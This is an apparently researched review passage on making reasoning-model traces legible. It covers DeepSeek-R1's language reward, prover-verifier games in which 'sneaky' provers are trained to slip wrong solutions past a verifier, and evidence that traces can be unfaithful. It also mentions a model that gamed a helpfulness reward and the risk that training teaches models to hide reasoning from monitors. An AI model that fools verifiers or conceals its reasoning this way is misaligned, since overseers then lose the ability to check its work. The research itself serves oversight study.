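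3. Human annotators rewrote some of the traces in a natural, conversational style.
4. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, used those as examples and rewrote more traces in the same style. Its instructions included translating each trace into the language of the question.
5. People checked the results.

The researchers preferred traces that began by making sense of the problem, then reasoned in detail, reflecting and checking along the way. They also wanted the reasoning in the first person, and R1 writes "I" more often than R1-Zero, which tended to write "we" or use no pronoun. DeepSeek-AI calls its motive "primarily product-driven", because users find this kind of reasoning more intuitive and engaging. It also warns that the style may lead users to trust the model too much, and that the lively reasoning mostly reflects the company's engineering choices.

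Graders of proofs and medical interviews tend to prefer reasoning without false starts and rechecking, but DeepSeek's readable style keeps both. That should make the style less likely to conflict with capability, since R1-Zero developed the same habits when only right answers counted.

The effect on faithfulness is harder to judge. R1 learned from an edited version of the text that R1-Zero had used to reach its answers. R1 may well do its real reasoning in the new style. But it learned to write "Hmm, let me check" partly from examples that people had edited to sound natural, so the phrase is weak evidence of uncertainty.

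Some of the training traces almost certainly contained steps the model didn't need to write out to get the answer. DeepSeek-AI wanted examples for very easy sums, so it gave DeepSeek-V3 a sample trace for 5 + 4 to imitate. The trace starts with 5, adds 4 and gives the total as 9, which a model that can solve competition problems doesn't need to write down.

### A reward for staying in one language

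The next stage was reinforcement learning again, with the reward for right answers and a new one for language consistency:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the trace

DeepSeek-AI added the accuracy reward and the language reward. If 150 of a trace's 200 words are in the target language and the answer is right, the total is 1 + 0.75 = 1.75. A right answer whose trace has no words in the target language gets 1, the same as a wrong answer whose trace is entirely in that language.

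Such extreme cases are probably rare, but the language reward can matter even when traces differ by only a few words, because training scales each reward relative to those of the other attempts at the same problem. Suppose all 16 attempts are right, and eight traces are entirely in the target language while the other eight are 98% in it. The rewards are 2 and 1.98, but the advantages are +1 and −1, about as large as those that separate right answers from wrong ones. The language reward should therefore have the most influence on problems the model already solves reliably.

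A word count is harder to game than a learned grader, but it measures only a small part of legibility. Nonsense written entirely in the target language would get full marks, and a precise English term in a Chinese trace would lower the score.

### Grading the summary instead of the trace

DeepSeek-AI then used this model to generate about 600,000 new traces. It kept only those with correct answers and threw out any with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of DeepSeek-V3-Base on the whole set.

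In the last stage, DeepSeek-AI did more reinforcement learning and added reward models trained on preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. R1 writes a summary for the user after its trace, and DeepSeek-AI judged helpfulness on the summary alone, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. This resembles the way the geometry experts separated planning from writing up. When a summary scores well, training also reinforces the trace before it, but polishing the trace doesn't directly raise the reward.

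DeepSeek had good reason to be careful, because in one training run the model it was training got worse at competitive programming even as its scores from the helpfulness reward model kept rising.

DeepSeek judged harmlessness on the whole response, including the reasoning trace, because the trace can contain harmful material too. This puts direct training pressure on the trace, so a model could learn to leave out objectionable reasoning that still affects what it does.

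### What happened to the scores

| Stage | Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning for right answers and format | 77.9% |
| R1, first stage | Base model fine-tuned on a few thousand readable traces | 59.0% |
| R1, second stage | Reinforcement learning for right answers and language consistency | 74.0% |
| R1, third stage | Base model fine-tuned afresh on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% |
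| R1, finished | Reinforcement learning that also rewards helpfulness and harmlessness | 79.8% |

R1-Zero scored 88.1% on CNMO 2024, a Chinese high-school competition, while the first stage of R1 scored 58.0% and the finished model 78.8%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, R1-Zero scored 75.8% and the finished R1 71.5%. The finished R1 did better on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, scoring 65.9% compared with R1-Zero's 50.0%.

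DeepSeek-AI attributes the first drop to the small number of fine-tuning examples. That is plausible, because the model that scored 59.0% was a base model that had imitated a few thousand traces and had not yet had any reinforcement learning, rather than a more readable version of R1-Zero. The base model scored 15.6% on AIME at the start of R1-Zero's training, so fine-tuning on the readable traces alone closed more than two-thirds of the gap to R1-Zero. To find out whether the readable style lowered the score, DeepSeek-AI would have needed to fine-tune the same base model on the same number of unedited R1-Zero traces, and it reports no such comparison.

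The differences between R1-Zero and the finished R1 are no easier to explain, because R1 had more data, more stages of training and more goals. Its gains in programming could come from the roughly 211,000 coding examples in the third stage. Its losses on CNMO and GPQA could come from the more readable style or from something else. For example, DeepSeek-AI found that safety training made R1 refuse some questions on a Chinese test of factual knowledge. R1 scored 63.7% on that test, but could have scored over 70% without the safety training.

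The size of the changes is also uncertain. R1's 1.9-point lead on AIME is less than one problem out of 30. The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* gave the same scores for R1 but lower ones for R1-Zero, 71.0% on AIME and 73.3% on GPQA. By those figures, R1 gained 8.8 points on AIME and lost only 1.8 on GPQA.

The scores show that a model with readable traces can be about as capable as R1-Zero, and much better at programming. But we can't tell from them whether R1 would have been even better if DeepSeek-AI had used the same data and training without changing the style of the traces.

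### The language reward on its own

DeepSeek-AI ran one controlled test of the language reward. It took a 7-billion-parameter model that already imitated R1's traces and gave it reinforcement learning with and without the reward. The model mixed languages more and more during training without the reward, but its traces stayed consistent when the reward was included. Performance in mathematics was about the same either way, and coding was slightly worse with the reward. DeepSeek-AI accepted the loss because people prefer the more readable output.

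This is much better evidence about the reward than the stage-by-stage scores are, but it covers only one small model and one aspect of readability. It doesn't show how using the first person, short paragraphs or a conversational tone affects performance.

The reward also didn't end language mixing. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, gave R1 and R1-Zero 500 mathematics problems in Chinese. R1 switched language on 27.1% of them and R1-Zero on 10.9%, the opposite of what DeepSeek-AI's account would suggest. Li and colleagues think this may be because they always took the model's most likely next token, whereas DeepSeek-AI sampled with some randomness. But R1 mixed less than R1-Zero when measured by words, as in the reward, rather than by switches, with 0.38% of its text in the wrong language compared with 0.82% of R1-Zero's. R1 seems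 to have made many brief switches, which barely lowered its reward under DeepSeek-AI's formula.

### Why a model might switch languages

Li and colleagues studied QwQ-32B-Preview, which mixes languages much more than R1. One of its Chinese traces uses the English word "undefined" for division by zero. The nearest Chinese terms are more ambiguous, since one can also mean "meaningless", and each takes two tokens instead of one. Using the English word is a little like an expert's shorthand, which is compact and exact for the expert but inconvenient for some readers. In other cases, the model got stuck and switched languages entirely, and usually still failed to solve the problem.

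Most language switches probably don't affect whether the final answer is right. Li and colleagues compared what happened with and without a switch at 2,670 points in the model's traces for Chinese college-entrance problems. About 76% of the switches made no difference to correctness, 14% turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 10% turned a right answer into a wrong one.

Li and colleagues also blocked English entirely by preventing the model from choosing any English token. This reduced accuracy by 5.6 percentage points on the 500 mathematics problems in Chinese. Accuracy rose on the college-entrance problems, which the model solved better in Chinese, though it kept switching to English when it could. Li and colleagues point out that blocking tokens may itself do some harm, because it forces the model to depart from the reasoning it would have produced. A model trained with a language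 reward can adapt, so these results may overstate how much such a reward would reduce accuracy.

### Does keeping to one language cost accuracy?

The closest follow-up to DeepSeek-AI's own test is *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025), which trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on grade-school mathematics in Ukrainian. Rewarding only right answers reduced the share of Ukrainian words in the model's output from about 83% to 0.3%, with English replacing them, and raised accuracy from 53.8% to 70.9%. Adding a language reward like DeepSeek-AI's kept the model reasoning in Ukrainian, but its accuracy rose by less. Making the model's sampling less random during training also kept its output about 81% Ukrainian, with accuracy between 63.5% and 65.6%.

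The loss in accuracy depended heavily on the language. The same model and a small Qwen model both improved when trained on Chinese problems without a language reward, while writing more than 92% Chinese, so the reward would have had little to correct. A third model, trained almost entirely on English text, abandoned Chinese as well. The researchers also tested the reward on general-knowledge questions in Korean, where it lowered accuracy from 31.5% to 31.0%. That difference is too small to mean much, particularly when guessing among the four options would score about 25%.

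Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, found a similar pattern by restricting which scripts a model could use in its trace. They gave three models trained to imitate R1 logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Keeping to the script of the question caused almost no loss of accuracy for puzzles in English, French and Chinese, but it gave the lowest accuracy of any option for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Making the models reason in the Latin alphabet raised accuracy on the Hindi puzzles by at least 44%.

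Allowing Latin and Chinese script together did no better than allowing just one. This suggests that the models benefited from reasoning in a language they were good at, and that mixing languages added little. In earlier work, also on logic puzzles, Xie and colleagues found that answers without language mixing were more accurate.

Other methods of controlling the language a model reasons in can also reduce accuracy. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that forcing mainly English-trained reasoning models to think in the language of the question usually changed scores by only 1 or 2 points for widely used languages. But for the larger models tested, the method that enforced the language most consistently was also the least accurate. In *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025), fine-tuning on 100 to 250 examples made models much more likely to think in the user's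 language but markedly less accurate.

These experiments confirm that requiring a model to reason in one language can reduce its capability, mostly when it reasons poorly in that language. All of DeepSeek-AI's reinforcement learning questions were in Chinese or English, the two languages its models handle best, so the slight loss in its own test is about what one would expect. A developer who applied the same reward to Ukrainian or Hindi should expect a larger loss.

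### Fluent traces and accurate ones

How a model mixes languages may also matter. In *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) collected traces from 17 models in 23 languages and had another model rate the mixed ones for fluency (whether the switches sounded natural) and accuracy (whether the words had the right meaning). More accurate switching was associated with more correct answers, but fluency had no significant relationship with correctness. For example, models answering Burmese questions wrote traces that read smoothly but used the wrong words. A grader who judged traces by how natural they sounded would have rated these too highly.

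Unpredictable switching was correlated with wrong answers, but it may not have caused them. A model that is struggling with a problem might both switch erratically and get it wrong. Lin and Jurgens adjusted for differences between models and in question difficulty, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The language of a trace may also carry information about the computation behind it. Wang, Lange and colleagues used a technique that reads a rough guess at the next token from each layer of the network. When one of the models worked on Hindi puzzles, these guesses were mostly in the Latin alphabet, and Hindi script appeared only in the last few layers. As the puzzles got harder, the Latin alphabet became more common both inside the network and in the trace. If a developer required Hindi throughout, the trace could still record the same steps faithfully, but it would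 no longer reflect this shift, and the reader would lose a clue about how the model was working.

A developer could instead let the model reason in any language and require only the answer to be in the user's language, much as DeepSeek-AI judged helpfulness on the summary alone. Small models don't do this reliably. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested this approach in eight languages. On the hardest problems, the answers of a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1 were less than 90% consistent with the user's language in six of the eight. *Think Natively* (2025) keeps the language reward and adds a second reward for reasoning that agrees with the model's reasoning in English, so that the model can learn to use its stronger language as a guide while writing in the user's.

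## Training solutions that a weaker checker can verify

DeepSeek-AI's scores don't show how much R1's readable style reduced its performance, because its models differed in many other ways. Kirchner and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, measured this kind of loss more directly by training the same starting model in different ways. The version whose solutions people could check was less accurate than the version trained only to be right, a loss they call a legibility tax.

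### Solutions trained only to be right

Kirchner and colleagues used grade-school word problems with one numerical answer. They started with a model from the GPT-4 family that had been lightly fine-tuned on mathematics, including solutions written by people, and trained it with an outcome reward, which gave no credit for the explanation. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

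To measure legibility, the researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct. The contractors had to judge the whole solution without scratch paper, a calculator, or feedback on their performance. They saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so guessing would score about 50%. After dropping four people who did no better than chance, the researchers had nearly 16,000 judgments.

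The contractors judged the starting model's solutions reliably. As the outcome training went on, the contractors became slower and less accurate, especially on problems that the model often got wrong. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the study, reports that their errors nearly doubled.

### Completeness and soundness

The proposed remedy is a prover-verifier game, which Anil and colleagues introduced in 2021. It draws on computer science research on how a weak checker can get reliable answers from a powerful party it doesn't trust. Here the prover is the large model that writes solutions. The verifier is a much smaller model that reads a problem x and a solution z, then gives a score v(x, z) from 0 to 1 for how likely the solution is to be correct.

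Let c(x, z) be 1 if the solution's final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let h(x) be the solution that a helpful prover writes. Ideally, two conditions would hold:

Completeness: for every problem x, c(x, h(x)) = 1 and v(x, h(x)) = 1

Soundness: for every problem x and every solution z that a prover of the same kind could write, if c(x, z) = 0 then v(x, z) = 0

Completeness means that the helpful prover is always right and the verifier always accepts its solutions. Soundness means that no prover, even one trying to cheat, can get a wrong answer accepted. Both are necessary because a verifier could avoid rejecting good solutions by accepting everything, or avoid accepting wrong answers by rejecting everything.

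No neural network meets these conditions perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues aimed to meet them approximately. Their c also depends only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through a wrong step counts as correct. Uesato and colleagues' experiment produced one such solution, which claimed "there are 2 days in a day".

### One round of the game

Training alternates between the verifier and the prover, using separate sets of problems:

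1. The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones. It starts afresh each round, with examples from the original prover and all the later ones.
2. The prover, a single model, writes solutions under one of two instructions. When it has to be helpful, the reward favors solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. When it has to be "sneaky", the reward favors solutions that are incorrect and convince the verifier.
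3. The round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as highly as the helpful prover's right ones. These wrong solutions then go into the verifier's next set of examples, so the same trick is less likely to work again.

OpenAI illustrates how the tricks changed with a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The father is therefore 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly found that Shawna was 9 but then wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. By the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. A reader can catch the first mistake by checking one multiplication, but the arithmetic in the second solution is all correct, so the reader has to go back to the question to find the error.

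The theory behind the game requires any right answer to earn the helpful prover more than any wrong one. The reward that worked best in practice breaks this rule. It compares each solution's verifier score with the average for several attempts at the same problem, and gives a flat −1 to anything at or below average. These invented scores show what the helpful prover would get:

| Final answer | Verifier's score, relative to the average | Reward |
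|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Wrong | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Right | −0.3 | −1 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −1 |

The third solution is correct but gets a lower reward than the incorrect second solution because the verifier rated it unconvincing. A brief but correct shortcut could easily end up in the third row. This reward may therefore explain some of the accuracy the method loses, though the researchers didn't test that.

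The researchers also tried a reward that kept to the rule, with a fixed penalty for any wrong answer from the helpful prover and any right answer from the sneaky one. With this reward, the verifier didn't steadily become harder to fool. They suspect that the two provers quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to find mistakes. With the reward in the table, the two styles were easy to tell apart in the first round but almost indistinguishable by the last.

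### When only convincingness counts

A simpler method would drop the two roles and reward the prover for high scores from the verifier, as developers do when they train a model on scores from a reward model. But, as with the step scorers, a wrong solution that exploits one of the verifier's mistakes would receive the same reward as an honest solution with the same score. If these wrong solutions are easier to write, training will favor them.

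Kirchner and colleagues tried this too. In each round they trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its answers were right, then added its solutions to the verifier's examples and started again. Later verifiers generally took longer to fool, so the verifier learned something from the attacks. But contractors did not judge the solutions more accurately from one round to the next.

### The size of the tax

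In the full game, the helpful prover became more accurate over successive rounds, and contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. The method prevented the loss of legibility that came with outcome training, but the final solutions were only as legible as the starting model's.

| Model | Accuracy | How well people judged its solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | About 40% | Reliably |
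| Trained only to be right | About 80% | Nearly twice as many errors |
| Helpful prover after the game | About 60% | About as well as at the start |

Kim and Lee (2026) give the figures of 60% and 80% in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, so the tax was about 20 percentage points. That is far more than the slight loss in coding that DeepSeek-AI saw from its language reward. OpenAI reports that the game achieved half of the gain from outcome training, which implies a starting accuracy of about 40%.

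This estimate may well be too high. The prover had to work out the answer and persuade the verifier in the same text, which Kirchner and colleagues say may have limited its accuracy. They could also have narrowed both gaps by stopping the outcome training earlier, when the model's solutions were less accurate but easier to read, but they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop.

### How weak the verifier should be

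People may one day have to check models far more capable than themselves, so developers want to know how much weaker than the prover a verifier can be for the method to work. Kirchner and colleagues tested verifiers of different sizes, measured by training computation. Those between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's size all gave similar results.

When the verifier was one ten-thousandth the size of the prover, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. Asked for the age of Shawna's father, one prover wrote line after line about defining "useful concepts" and "useful notations", then answered 385 dollars. The researchers suggest that such a small verifier may be unable to check the work. If the verifier can't follow an argument, the prover can only learn what kind of wording it scores highly.

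Training also failed when the verifier was as large as the prover. The prover became accurate, but its solutions were hard to read, and the verifier did not become more robust from round to round. One possible reason is that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself. A stronger verifier may also accept solutions that are too terse for a person to follow. The researchers did not tune the training separately for each verifier size, so better settings might make training work at either extreme.

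Within the range of sizes that worked, larger verifiers were harder to fool. The researchers tested this by training new provers solely to fool them. After the first round, no new prover learned to fool a verifier a hundredth of its size within the allotted training, but a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable until the fifth round.

### Easy problems and hurried readers

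As Kirchner and colleagues say, it is surprising that training against a small model helped people at all. But the problems were easy and their solutions fairly standard, so the small model and the contractors may have had trouble with the same things. On a research-level proof, a small model and a mathematician might need quite different kinds of help.

The 45-second limit makes the result harder to interpret. Contractors knew from the instructions that they might not have time to read everything, and outcome training had made the solutions longer. Some of their extra errors may have come from running out of time rather than from failing to understand. Someone reviewing an important decision would take longer, and might find a long solution tedious but still be able to check it.

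The researchers also left out problems for which a model's sampled solutions were all right or all wrong, about a third in each round, because they wanted a right and a wrong solution to each problem. That was sensible, but it removed many of the problems the model could solve every time, where people's judgment had suffered least, so the loss of legibility across all problems could be smaller than the loss they measured.

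Three of the human results are weaker still because they come from an earlier pilot with ten contractors: sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch, rewarding convincingness alone did not improve legibility, and people struggled with solutions trained against a full-size verifier. The contractors saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or tiredness could have changed their scores. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed. The main comparison, which produced the legibility tax, doesn't depend on it.

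Every problem also needed a known answer, both to train the verifier and to reward the prover. There may be no known answer to the problems where an overseer most needs help. The researchers hope that a model trained on problems with known answers would keep writing clear solutions to problems without them, but they trained on only one dataset and didn't test this.

A contractor can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, for example by rejecting a solution over a clumsy sentence when the mistake is elsewhere. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) notes that most research on oversight records only whether the judge's verdict was right. Its datasets, which cover medicine, law, science, programming and other subjects, also record where the mistake is or what it is. One set contains arguments that correctly call a program right or wrong but misidentify its errors.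 Rerunning Kirchner's experiment with similar material would show whether people were finding the flaws or going by general impressions. Recchia and colleagues consider it an open question whether legibility holds up on harder problems.

The theory doesn't offer much protection here either. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the classical guarantees assume a verifier that carries out every check exactly. A person may get a check wrong even with precise instructions, and an honest model may fail to answer a fair question.

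### Easy to check without being human or faithful

The game never rewards the prover for reasoning like a person. The starting model had learned partly from human solutions, and a small penalty for moving too far from that model probably helped keep the helpful prover's style familiar. But a verifier could in principle accept a solution that no person would have thought of, as long as each step was easy to confirm.

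A reader can check a mathematical proof line by line even when it looks unlike a human one, though it may take longer to see its overall strategy. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared AI and human proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements* by the earlier results each proof cited. The AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to the human ones, and they were more likely to diverge from the human ones on propositions with more complex proofs.

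A proof can also look thorough and be hard to check. For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), expert referees graded 39 solutions from four AI systems to ten mathematics problems. They repeatedly found that the solutions covered routine parts in great detail and glossed over the hardest steps, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or citing papers that did not contain the result. Koedinger and Anderson's geometry experts did roughly the reverse when they planned, keeping the key inferences and skipping the routine ones. A grader who counted written steps could easily prefer the AI solutions, even though they omit the steps a reader most needs.

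Checkability doesn't guarantee faithfulness either, because the definitions of completeness and soundness don't depend on how the prover found the answer. The verifier should accept a correct long multiplication even if the model actually used the shortcut to get the answer.

### One model solves and another explains

Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the legibility tax by letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn its working into a clear solution. They also thought this was safer than training the reasoning itself to be legible, because that might teach a model to hide its intentions.

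Kim and Lee built such a system. They first trained a small model, Llama-2-7b-chat, solely to get grade-school problems right. They then froze this solver and trained another copy of the model as a translator, which rewrites the solver's working for a smaller verifier. In its honest role, the translator must keep the solver's answer, right or wrong, but it also has a sneaky role in which it argues for a wrong answer.

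This changes the definition of completeness. In Kirchner's version, the prover has to be right on every problem. In Kim and Lee's, the verifier has to accept the translation whenever the answer is right:

Completeness: for every problem x, if c(x, z) = 1 then v(x, z) = 1, where z is the translation of the solver's solution

A solver can then be wrong on some problems without violating completeness, and soundness requires the verifier to reject the translations of its mistakes.

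| System | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver, trained only to be right | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, trained with a version of Kirchner's game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. The comparison with the ordinary game is less informative, because Kim and Lee's version differed from the original in several ways and they stopped it after four rounds, since the sneaky prover was no longer catching up. The single prover also had to write its proof without reasoning first, which they say could be another main cause of its low score. Giving it a private draft might have closed much of the gap without a second model.

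The system removes the legibility tax only if people can check the translations, and Kim and Lee did not test this with people. Their own example gives some cause for doubt. The task is to find how many books a library lends in total if it lends 42 one day and three times as many the next. Before training, the translator wrote 42 × 3 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, it wrote that 42 books were borrowed on the first day and 126 on the second, then gave "Answer: 168" without showing the addition, although the instructions asked for no logical leaps.

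Anyone can supply that addition, and perhaps the verifier could too. But the training rewarded the translator for satisfying one verifier, so it didn't reward keeping a step which that verifier didn't need. On harder problems, the missing step might be one that a person needs. The sneaky translator's solution to the same problem contained the same two steps and gave the answer as 126, so a reader of either solution has to work out the last step.

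The honest translator also has to write up the solver's wrong answers, and ideally those write-ups would be easy to reject. With Kim and Lee's settings, a translation of a wrong answer loses a flat 2 points if the verifier finds it less convincing than average, but fewer than 2 if it is more convincing. The training therefore gives the translator some incentive to make wrong answers moderately persuasive.

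### Keeping the explanation close to the working

Kim and Lee call their translator faithful when its answer matches the solver's. This is a much weaker standard than faithfulness to what produced the answer. Their instructions ask the translator to use the solver's reasoning, but no reward depends on whether it does. The solver could use the difference of two squares and the translator could present long multiplication, as in method C from the earlier example. Using two models at least makes it clear that the explanation is produced separately from the answer, and a developer who keeps the solver's trace can compare it with the translation.

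*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) includes such a comparison. One model rewrites a proof as blocks that another can verify separately, and is instructed to preserve the original's logic, order and wording. A separate checker sends the rewrite back if it finds discrepancies, but after three attempts the system proceeds even if the checker still finds some. *Theoria* (2026) similarly rewrites a model's answer as a starting state and a series of changes to it, so that a verifier can judge each change instead of scoring the whole solution. Both methods can show that a rewrite matches the written solution, but not that the written solution matches the computation behind it.

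Another way to discourage leaps is to make the explanation teach something. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025), a teacher model earns more when its explanation makes a student model more likely to produce the correct solution. It loses reward for any passage that the student would find very improbable given the question and the explanation so far. The score takes account of the worst passage as well as the average, so the teacher can't hide one hard leap among many easy lines. (Other researchers measure legibility by having weaker models continue a trace.)

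In research mathematics, systems often separate finding a proof from checking it. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes how OpenAI produced ten results. An internal model found the arguments, people wrote the papers with a model's help, and the model then translated the results into Lean. Because Lean checks every step mechanically, it comes much closer to soundness than a small neural network can. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended. Lean's check can establish a theorem without making its proof easier for people to follow.

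Verifiers that read ordinary prose have also improved. In *QED* (2026), an AI verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs from 18 research projects, and experts agreed with all 17 acceptances. This is encouraging evidence of soundness, but a verifier that was wrong in one of every six acceptances would still get 17 right in a row about 5% of the time. The result doesn't measure completeness, because some of the 197 rejected proofs may have been correct. It also doesn't show how well the verifier would perform against a sneaky prover, because the candidates came from a system that was trying to solve the problems.

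In *SCOPE* (2026), a model makes about six choices per problem from a set of defined operations, an engine carries them out, and a separate program compiles the proof text, so the model is never asked for an explanation. The record of these choices is accurate because the system built the proof from them, and the researchers used it to trace all 101 of the system's errors to the last step. The record doesn't show why the model made a choice, and the model had assigned a probability of at least 90% to 55 of the wrong ones. The method also needs a set of operations that covers the subject, which is much easier to provide for formal mathematics than for medical diagnosis.

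## Which reasoning helps the model and which helps the reader

Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write solutions that suited one small verifier, and those solutions also suited hurried contractors. But a trace that serves one reader well may serve another badly, whether the reader is a member of the public, a specialist checking a result or a small model learning from a large one.

### Four kinds of trace for the same questions

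*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) tests whether the traces that train a model best are also the ones people find clearest. The test questions are about overlapping dates. In one, the listed facts include that Morus Hasratyan worked for Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966 and for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. The question is who else employed him while he was at the university.

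The researchers fine-tuned four small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on right answers preceded by one of four kinds of trace:

- R1's own traces, from questions it had answered correctly
- summaries of those traces in under 100 words, by the commercial model GPT-4o-mini
- explanations of R1's reasoning, also by GPT-4o-mini
- algorithmic traces, which consist of one sentence classifying the time relation ("during", in this case) and one quoting the relevant facts

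Training on R1's own traces produced the most accurate model in three of four cases, the exception being Qwen3-8B. The algorithmic traces are correct by construction, but models trained on them performed worse than models trained on R1's traces, the summaries or the explanations.

The researchers also recruited 100 people online, 25 for each kind of trace. Each person read five questions with their answers and traces, and rated statements about them from 1 to 5.

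| | R1's traces | Summaries | Explanations | Algorithmic traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Helped me understand why" the model reached its answer | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| Easy to follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| No major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand (lower is easier) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

The paper calls these medians, but whole-number ratings rarely have a median like 3.31, so they are probably averages. R1's traces did worst on every measure. Their clarity ratings were still above the midpoint of 3, so people seem to have found them tiring rather than incomprehensible.

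### What made R1's traces unpopular and useful

The four kinds of trace differ in much more than readability. One question that people rated was what other position the politician Gilbert Collard held while he was in the European Parliament. R1's trace is about 320 words long. It goes through his other posts, goes back and forth on whether party membership counts as a position, and includes doubts about whether some of the listed facts are correct. The explanation is about 200 words long and the algorithmic trace about 40. People may have disliked R1's traces for their length, their indecision or their chatty style, and the experiment can't separate these reasons.

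The ratings for gaps are particularly odd because people saw far fewer gaps in the algorithmic traces, yet the algorithmic trace about Collard never mentions when he entered parliament and doesn't rule out any other post, while R1's trace does both. People had the list of facts in front of them and could easily fill in what was missing, so they may have been rating how little effort the trace demanded rather than how much it covered. The ratings also don't show which traces would have helped people catch a mistake, because the raters didn't have to find one, unlike Kirchner and colleagues' contractors.

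Length probably affected the models too. A model that imitates R1's long traces gets more steps of computation before it answers than one that imitates the two-sentence algorithmic traces. The extra computation could explain R1's advantage even if being hard to read does not itself make a trace more useful to the model.

The same three researchers provide some support for this in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025). They trained models on the date questions with no traces, with correct algorithmic traces, or with incorrect traces that give the wrong time relation and quote the wrong facts but still end in the right answer.

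| Model | No trace | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |

In all three models, the traces people liked best gave lower accuracy than writing no trace. After training on correct traces, the smaller Llama quoted the right facts 79% of the time but answered correctly only 40% of the time, although the answer normally appears in those facts. Strict marking of answers with several parts may explain some of the gap. Even so, the model evidently wasn't just copying its answer from its trace. The short traces were easy to follow, but the model's answers don't seem to have depended on them.

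The pattern depends on the task. Correct traces gave the best results on questions people typed into Bing, while using no trace gave the best results on simple logic stories.

These experiments all fine-tuned models of at most 8 billion parameters to imitate reasoning traces, using question-answering tasks that a layperson can follow. They show that a trace people like can be poor training material. Because none of them used rewards, they don't show what would happen if a developer rewarded a capable model for writing such traces.

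### Training on reasoning about the wrong problem

After training on incorrect traces, the two smaller models named the wrong time relation about 80% of the time, but answered correctly slightly more often than models that wrote no trace. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), from the same university group, reports a stronger version of this result in mazes.

They used A* search, a standard way to find a shortest path. At each step, the algorithm explores the cell with the lowest value of

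f = g + h

where g is the number of moves from the start and h is an estimate of the number left. For a cell three moves from the start, with the goal two columns across and four rows up, g is 3, h is 6 and f is 9. A program can record every cell the algorithm considers, and another program can check whether such a record is valid. This gives the researchers something that ordinary language doesn't, a trace with an exact meaning.

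Researchers trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some models learned from the correct trace for each maze, which is a record of a search through it, followed by the correct path. Others learned from swapped traces, where each maze came with the trace from a different maze but still with its own correct path. On mazes without loops, a model trained on paths alone solved 10.0%, one trained on correct traces solved 79.9%, and one trained on swapped traces solved 83.3%. On more open mazes, training on correct traces gave 56.2% and training on swapped traces gave 89.1%. None of the traces written by the models trained on swapped traces was valid for the maze being solved.

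When the researchers swapped only some of the traces, accuracy first fell, then recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. They conclude that a consistent pattern matters more than a correct one. *Position* (2025), by the same group, also defends this view and objects to calling such text "thinking". The accuracy figures also fit another explanation, that the irrelevant text still gives the model extra computation, which it uses to solve its own maze without writing about it.

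In one case, reinforcement learning with an outcome reward made the mismatch worse. A model trained on correct traces for the open mazes improved from 56% to 89%, but the share of its correct paths that came with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%. Rewarding only right answers can therefore make a model's traces less accurate, even if it was first trained on correct ones.

Valmeekam and colleagues argue that traces don't have to be meaningful, not that they never can be. They consider it unwise to rely on traces for safety monitoring until there is more than circumstantial evidence that traces correspond to a model's internal computation.

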